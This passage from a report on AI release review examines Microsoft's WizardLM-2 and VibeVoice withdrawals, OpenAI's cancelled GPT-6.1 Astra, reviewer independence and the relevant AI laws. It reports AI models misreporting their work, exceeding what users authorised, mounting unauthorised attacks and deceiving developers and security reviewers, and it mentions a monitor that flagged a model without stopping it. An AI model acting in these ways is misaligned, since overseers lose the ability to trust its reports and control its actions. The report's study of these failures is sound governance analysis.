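For the literature model, the main danger is an accident, such as a patient following a wrong dose. If the base model's terms allow it, the institute could keep a permissive licence, describe its guidelines as advice and add an automatic gate that asks for an email address. It would give up a legal claim it could probably never afford to pursue, but it could reach far more than 60 people the next time someone finds a fault.

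## What happened when review stopped a release, was skipped or was followed by misuse?

Developers publish their review procedures far more often than the results, but in three cases outsiders could see part of what happened. Microsoft researchers missed a required test before publishing the open language model WizardLM-2. Microsoft removed the code of its open speech model VibeVoice after finding that people were using it in ways it had not intended. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not an open model, after poor test results.

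### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

In mid-April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 and presented it as one of the most powerful open language models. Within hours, Microsoft deleted it from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April. The team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before a release. It said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and was trying to finish the test quickly.

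Toxicity testing measures how often a model writes insulting or hateful text. When Microsoft released the weights of WizardLM-2, nobody there seems to have had a toxicity result to consider.

Copies of the model remained available after Microsoft withdrew it. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and posted it again on both sites. The project's Discord channel also linked to further copies. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and it does not seem to have published the test result or put the model back.

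There is no evidence that WizardLM-2 was more toxic than other open models, and it might have passed the test without any changes. If so, following the process would only have delayed the release by a few days. The team apparently did not realise that it was taking an irreversible step to save that time.

The team's explanation is only a few sentences long and doesn't cover who else knew about the launch or whether anyone could have stopped it. But the team was evidently able to post the weights with a required test missing. If Microsoft had kept the publishing account locked until every required result was on file, the team could not have posted them after forgetting the test.

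The apology also suggests a risk that written procedures can create. A team that has released models before may follow the old procedure from habit and never look for a new one. When an institute changes its process, the single point of contact should therefore write to every group that has published in the past few years, even those with no open request. Microsoft also introduced its dashboard of completed requirements in 2024, but it does not seem to have publicly linked the tool to WizardLM-2.

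### VibeVoice and the foreseen misuse

VibeVoice-TTS turns a written script into speech. Microsoft's project page, *VibeVoice*, gives most of the known timeline:

| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Published VibeVoice-TTS, which can produce 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers |
| 5 September 2025 | Removed the model's code |
| 3 December 2025 | Published VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model that starts speaking after about 0.3 seconds |
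| 16 December 2025 | Added experimental voices for the smaller model |
| May 2026 | Still linked to the original model's weights, with its online demo disabled |

Eleven days after the release, Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what those uses were, how many it had found or how it had found them. They may have included cloning real people's voices without the explicit, recorded consent that the model card required, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

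The team had anticipated serious misuse. Microsoft's project page warns that people could use realistic synthetic speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. The warning probably dates from the first release, because it names that version's base model. Microsoft responded to the risk mostly by asking users to obey the law, avoid misleading others and preferably disclose that AI had produced the speech, requests that people planning a fraud would ignore.

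The abstract of the *VibeVoice Technical Report* presents the model as better than both open and proprietary systems for generating dialogue, so it would have been hard to argue that VibeVoice added nothing to the tools people already had. Such an improvement is worth publishing, and ICLR later accepted the work for an oral presentation. But reviewers also have reason to examine misuse more closely, because people who want convincing fakes are likely to seek out the strongest available tool.

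Microsoft does not seem to have disclosed which review VibeVoice passed. The WizardLM-2 apology shows that Microsoft already had a mandatory release process in 2024, and a voice-cloning tool could plausibly have qualified for the Sensitive Uses programme, because impersonation can cause serious psychological harm. But there is no public record of whether VibeVoice went to that programme, what the reviewers recommended or who approved the release. Reviewers may have missed the danger, or warned about it and been overruled.

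Removing the code only partly withdrew the model. It made the model less convenient to use, but people had already copied the code, and community copies stayed online. Microsoft was still linking to the weights the following May. On Hugging Face, 85 models cite the technical report, which suggests wide interest, but not all of them are copies, since at least one is a later Microsoft model.

### Did the real-time version prevent voice cloning?

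Microsoft's later model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, produces about 10 minutes of speech, compared with the first model's 90. Microsoft supplied voices for it, added experimental ones in nine languages and 11 styles of English, and promised more. This suggests that people normally choose one of Microsoft's voices instead of supplying a recording to imitate. If so, cloning a particular person's voice would be harder than with the first model.

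Microsoft does not explain on the project page how the restriction works, or whether it really is a restriction. A menu of approved voices in the accompanying software would be a weak safeguard, because anyone could edit the software. Leaving out the component that turns a recording into a new voice would be stronger, but a skilled user could try to build a replacement, so a release review should include an attempt to build one.

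The smaller model may also have introduced a new risk. Its delay of 0.3 seconds is short enough for a live conversation, so a fraudster could use the model to phone a victim and pretend to be from a bank. An invented voice would be enough, because the fraudster would not need to sound like any particular employee.

The first model was still available, so someone who wanted to clone a voice could use a copy of that instead. The restriction could limit what Microsoft's second release added to the problem, but it could not undo the first release.

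### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cancelled launch

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after slowing the launch to add safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

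On 28 September Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects:

- it was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done;
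- it went beyond what users had authorised, by continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, which makes both faults more serious. A user who leaves an agent to work alone relies on its report of what it did. If the agent exceeded its instructions and left that out, the user may not find out until something breaks.

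OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI did not publish the standard or the scores with its statement, and the press accounts do not identify who made the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But that framework covers dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI cancelled this release over the model's behaviour, so the decision may have followed a different process.

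### How strong is the Astra case as evidence?

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was costly, which makes it more convincing than a statement of good intentions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that OpenAI lost a launch just before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but replies that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so OpenAI had reason to expect the publicity to hurt it. OpenAI did limit its losses, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

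It is less clear that routine review caused the cancellation. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in the preceding months OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The tests gave OpenAI the reason to cancel, but public pressure may have made it more willing to do so. It might have released a model with the same scores a year earlier.

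Jain's comparison with the previous model also has a weakness. A rule that a new model must not behave worse than the last one is easy to apply, but it allows all the last one's faults. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Jackson reports that in simulations it made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Like an assessment of marginal risk, a release threshold therefore needs some fixed limits as well as a comparison.

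Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Reviewers have to measure how readily an agent stops at locked files, since one that always stops is of little use, and how readily it gets around them, since one that always does is dangerous. They similarly measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, argues that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix its cause. He wants evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, adds that agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict.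 He agrees with the decision to withhold the model, but says the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### What carries over to open weights

OpenAI was not going to release the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could have gone back to GPT-6 Astra if it had found the same faults after launch. The case for stopping a launch after results like these is stronger when the weights will be public, as OpenAI recognised when it delayed gpt-oss.

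An open agent should also stay within its limits even without safeguards that a downloader could leave out, such as a monitor that checks the agent's report against a log of its actions.

OpenAI could keep the rejected version private while it trained a better one, but a fully open developer such as Ai2 publishes versions from several stages of training. It might refuse to release a model in September and then publish the same weights in November as an intermediate version of its successor. A decision to withhold a model should state whether it also covers intermediate versions, and the reviewers should check the list of those versions before the successor comes out.

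Cancelling a public launch does not deal with risks inside the company. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed that test. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Smaller institutes also need protections for each stage. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage other people's systems during training if the team has connected it to the internet, and a release review comes too late to prevent that.

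### Routing, foresight and decision

The outcomes of the three cases depended on different parts of the review process: routing, foresight and decision. Routing means getting a release to the people and tests it needs. Foresight means identifying what could go wrong and adding a test or safeguard for it. Decision means acting on the results, even when that is expensive.

| Case | What mattered most | What could have helped, or did | What would probably not have helped |
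|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | Routing: the model skipped a required test | A locked publishing account | A better list of harms |
| VibeVoice | Probably foresight: the team named the danger but relied on users' good behaviour | A trial in which testers deliberately broke the rules | A locked account, if the team had every approval |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision: OpenAI acted on bad results | A willingness to lose the launch date | More tests, if nobody acted on them |

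The VibeVoice entry is the least certain. It would belong under "decision" if the reviewers had recommended against publishing the weights and a manager had overruled them. A written reason for the release would settle the question, even if Microsoft had kept it private until after the withdrawal.

Toxicity testing, the step missing from WizardLM-2's review, would have revealed little about VibeVoice, because VibeVoice reads aloud whatever script the user supplies and the words in a fraudulent phone call can be polite. Reviewers of a speech model need to test how convincingly it imitates someone and how easily people can remove its safeguards.

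Review prevents a harmful release only if the release reaches the reviewers, they identify the harm, and someone acts on their recommendation to stop it. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, review will stop about 73% of the releases it should (0.9³). An institute that finds its reviewers' reports excellent should still check whether every release reaches them and whether anyone has ever acted on a recommendation to stop.

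### Why public cases are a poor sample

Microsoft publishes many open models, and when it withdraws one, people notice because they have copies. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often correct a mistake before anyone outside recognises it. These cases alone therefore don't show that Microsoft's reviews fail and OpenAI's succeed.

None of the three cases became public through routine reporting. The WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice teams had to explain why something people were already using had disappeared, and OpenAI confirmed its cancellation after a newspaper reported it. If a reviewer persuades a team to remove private records from a dataset that nobody outside has heard of, the team has no missing product to explain and no news report to respond to, so the change leaves no public trace.

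The public record can be misleading. In an invented example, two institutes each make 200 releases over five years. Institute A takes on riskier projects, so more of its requests contain a serious fault.

| Over five years | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a serious fault | 20 | 5 |
| Faults that reviewers caught | 16 | 1 |
| Faults that reached the public | 4 | 4 |
| Faults that outsiders noticed | 2 | 2 |

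Institute A's reviewers caught 80% of the faults and Institute B's caught 20%, but a journalist comparing the two institutes would have no way to tell, because both have two known failures.

The successes that become public are not typical either. Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Kobie mentions two similar decisions. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019. Such decisions suggest that a company's models are powerful and its managers careful, so companies have more reason to publicise them than to announce that a reviewer found stolen data in a minor release. Cancellations may therefore be less rare than they seem, and those made public probably involve unusually prominent models.

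Review failures can also go unrecorded, because most people who use a cloned voice for fraud do not disclose which software they used. Microsoft found some misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days, but another model could cause the same harm for years without anyone tracing the harm to it. If no misuse of a developer's models has been reported, the reviews may be good, few people may use the models, or nobody may have looked for misuse.

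Even a well-documented cancellation is hard to judge, because nobody can observe the harm that the withheld model would have caused. GPT-6.1 Astra might have damaged thousands of users' businesses or only annoyed the users. Outsiders also cannot see whether reviewers are stopping too many harmless releases.

An institute can get a better estimate by testing its own reviewers. Someone outside the team could submit requests with planted faults, such as a base model whose licence forbids the planned release, a dataset with patients' names in one file, or a model card with a claim that no test supports. The reviewers would know that some requests had planted faults, but not which ones. Checking ten short forms would take the three-person team 20 of its 52 spare days. If the reviewers found seven of the ten faults, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 35% and 93%, so the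 institute would need several years of results to detect a change unless it was large. Someone also has to think of each fault before planting it, so the exercise would measure routing and ordinary care much better than foresight.

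## How independent can employed reviewers be, and what does the law require?

Planted faults can show whether reviewers notice a problem, but not whether they will keep raising it a week before a launch that their managers want. The developer pays the reviewers, decides their promotions, sets the release date and controls what they may see. A company also earns revenue from the release, and a non-profit gains citations, grants and reputation. Company reviewers may also own shares that rise after a successful launch.

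A reviewer can lower her standards without being ordered to. She may choose the milder of two defensible readings of a test result, or skip a test that would have taken another week. Managers may also prefer to keep reviewers who rarely cause delays.

People who do this work describe similar pressures. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, could not easily turn their concerns into the metrics that managers used, lost useful contacts whenever managers reorganised teams, and took a personal risk when they raised problems. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners, who often said that their employers acted mainly under outside pressure,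 such as bad press. Interviews can show how these pressures on staff work, but they can't measure how often the pressures change a release.

Developers can safeguard reviewers' independence with a reporting line outside the project, written reasons for overruling reviewers, board oversight, outside members, internal audit and protection for staff who raise concerns. Few developers promise most of these.

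### What developers promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each governance criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores. The median governance score was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

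| Safeguard | Highest score | The lowest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight developers at 0% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Board committee on risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine at 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Ten at 0% |
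| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Eight at 25% or less |

Developers did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Most therefore explain who makes the decision, but few say who may challenge it. A developer that adopted its peers' best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of examples.

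The study rates developers' documents rather than their conduct. A developer may have careful reviewers but publish little about them, or have a good policy and ignore it. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that received some of the highest governance scores. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

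The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also takes some account of conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade nine companies. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

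Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of major models. Their low grades may partly reflect how little they disclose, and only Z.ai of the four answered the institute's survey. Still, these developers most need a reliable check before release, and they give outsiders little reason to believe they have one. Neither rating covers Ai2.

### Who can overrule the reviewers?

Banks usually separate the people who take a risk from the people who challenge them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of these roles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had. An officer who shares the final decision on a launch cannot also be its independent critic, so the developer still needs other staff to challenge it.

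If reviewers report to someone outside the project, its leader can't punish them through their pay or appraisals. The conflict of interest remains, because the reviewers and the project leader usually still answer to the same chief executive, who wants both safety and revenue. Reviewers can also lose access, as some members of Google's responsibility team feared when the company moved them out of DeepMind. The person who sets the reviewers' pay should have no targets that depend on launches.

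OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but, for this reason, only 50% for the committee's power to challenge management. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' ability to override the group.

The case for making reviewers' advice binding is that leaders are most likely to override it when a launch is especially valuable to them. But reviewers make mistakes too, and if nobody could overrule them, a mistaken refusal would stand. They also lose little when a useful model is delayed. A developer could instead require leaders to give written reasons for overruling reviewers, and send those reasons to the board before the launch. There seems to be no study of whether written reasons change decisions, and they are unlikely to help if only the manager who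 wrote them reads them.

### Boards, outside members and auditors

A board can better assess those reasons if some directors can judge technical arguments and recognise weak tests without relying on managers to explain them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch together with the full board, gained such a member in September 2026. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

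Outside members of a review panel have less to lose than employees, because the developer does not pay their main salary. But the developer usually chooses them, decides what they see and can end their appointment, and it may also control what they publish. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues read contained a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A developer could make outside members more independent by appointing them for fixed terms, publishing their names and letting them release a short statement when they disagree.

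Internal auditors check whether the review happens as the developer says it does and whether the safeguards work, but leave it to reviewers to decide whether a model is safe. Auditors are also employees, so in most large companies they report to a committee of the board. Microsoft's policy mentions independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure.

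In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Auditors with that brief could notice that a test was missing, as one was for WizardLM-2, but they would probably not question a complete file in which reviewers had relied on users' good behaviour.

The institute with three reviewers cannot afford an audit department, but it could ask a trustee or a reviewer from another institute to check a random sample of its release files. If 4 of its 40 releases in a year skipped a required step, an auditor who checked 8 files would have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who checked 16 would have an 88% chance. Checking that a file is complete takes far less time than repeating the review.

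### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the writing of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework.

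Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

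According to 新智元's summary of his essay, he complained that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also described a training run in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. According to press accounts, the spokesperson did not answer his criticism of the pace of launches.

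Robinson knew the review process better than almost anyone who has criticised it in public, and his description of the launch schedule matches what workers elsewhere told Ali and colleagues, but he is only one witness. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier after its researchers raised concerns, so its reviewers could still affect a launch. Some online commenters wanted departing staff to disclose their shareholdings, which would help readers judge an author's motives but not whether the alarm went unanswered for two and a half hours.

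The case also shows the limits of rating companies' written frameworks. OpenAI's framework came second overall in the study by Stelling and colleagues, one percentage point behind Anthropic's. But the person who led the writing of OpenAI's framework still concluded that the company was not careful enough and that pressure to change would have to come from outside.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

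Robinson resigned before he published his criticism. Reviewers who want to keep their jobs need a safe way to raise concerns, and a written policy may not provide one. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an employer is punishing dissent or protecting secrets. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them,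 other reviewers may now hesitate to share worrying results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the people these staff may tell: the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over them at the company, or an authorised investigator. It does not list journalists. The largest companies must also give staff a way to report internally and anonymously.

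The act leaves some reviewers unprotected. Developers often hire contractors to test models, but legislators removed contractors from the act's protection before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the rules cover only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. A reviewer at Ai2's offices in Seattle would ordinarily have to rely on other laws.

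### California's and New York's laws

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similarly worded but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, the state opened its registration portal for developers and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

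Both acts cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ basic computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework has to describe, among other things,

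- how the developer judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it widely inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks;
- which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry all this out.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as the creation of a biological weapon.

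Neither act sets a minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A company could describe a review team that reports to the head of product and cannot stop a launch, and it would comply as long as the team worked as described. Neither act requires an internal auditor, an outside panel member or a written reason for overruling a reviewer.

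The acts give published promises legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This should help with a problem Stelling and colleagues found: xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without explaining why. But the threat of a fine also gives lawyers a reason to make the promises vague.

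Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties. Before or at release, they must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which they can do in a model card. Publishing weights counts as a release because New York's definition includes making a model available for copying or modification.

New York's definition of catastrophic risk also sets the baseline for one kind of marginal risk. It excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot discount its model's dangerous answers merely because a competitor's model gives the same ones. This partly avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk builds up gradually because each new model is compared only with those already released.

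### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has much lower thresholds. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", the potential to cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in that category because of its capabilities or reach.

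These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model poses systemic risks must also test for and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

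A code of practice offers one way to show compliance. Delaney and colleagues note that it applies only to developers that sign it, although the others still have to comply with the act. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, comes closest to a legal standard for independent review. Signatories agree to

- give a board committee or similar body the task of overseeing systemic risk;
- make a senior manager who does not run the business that creates the risk responsible for supporting and monitoring its management;
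- have internal auditors or outside assessors check the arrangements;
- give the staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives;
- tell staff every year about the policy that protects whistleblowers.

The code therefore contains most of the safeguards that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Their effect depends largely on how the Commission interprets words such as "sufficient", because an employer can sincerely believe its own reviewers are independent enough.

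The EU also partially exempts open-source models. Their developers do not have to keep the technical documentation for regulators, prepare the information for companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, and models with systemic risk get no exemption.

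Whether a developer qualifies can depend on the licence. A developer using Ai2's old medium-risk ImpACT licence would probably not have qualified, because users could not redistribute the original model. Apache 2.0, which Ai2 chose for OLMo, meets the redistribution condition.

### Is a non-profit with mid-sized open models covered?

A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If a developer trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest Olmo 3 models, on 6 trillion tokens, the training would take 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

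| Threshold | Operations | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, EU | 10²³ | About 12 times above |
| Systemic risk, EU | 10²⁵ | About 9 times below |
| Frontier model, California and New York | 10²⁶ | About 87 times below |

The model falls outside both American acts because of its size, not because its developer is a non-profit. New York's definition of a developer includes any non-governmental organisation. A non-profit that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have the lighter duties, and also the heavier ones if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

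In the EU, the example counts as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If its licence qualifies, the non-profit must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A fully open developer has already published the data, so the summary should be easy to write. The non-profit might argue that it has even fewer duties, because the act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". But supplying a model free of charge can still be commercial, and an institute with business partners or paid services would need legal advice before relying on that argument.

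The non-profit could reach the systemic-risk threshold sooner than it expects. A model with 70 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and extra training in reasoning would also count. The team should estimate the total training compute when it requests computing time, because a model above the threshold would lose the open-source exemption and the non-profit would have to assess its risks before release.

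Fine-tuning rarely brings an institute under these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If training the literature model's base took 10²³ operations, the institute would have to use more than 3 × 10²² to count as the developer. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 1/800 of that. New York's definition also depends on how much computation the developer itself used, so fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not ordinarily make the institute a frontier developer.

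So none of these three laws requires a non-profit like Ai2, with models of this size, to employ safety reviewers, let alone independent ones. Privacy, copyright and medical-device laws may still apply to particular releases. Funders and partners can also make review a condition of their support, and Ai2 linked its two review bodies to its part in the NAIRR programme.
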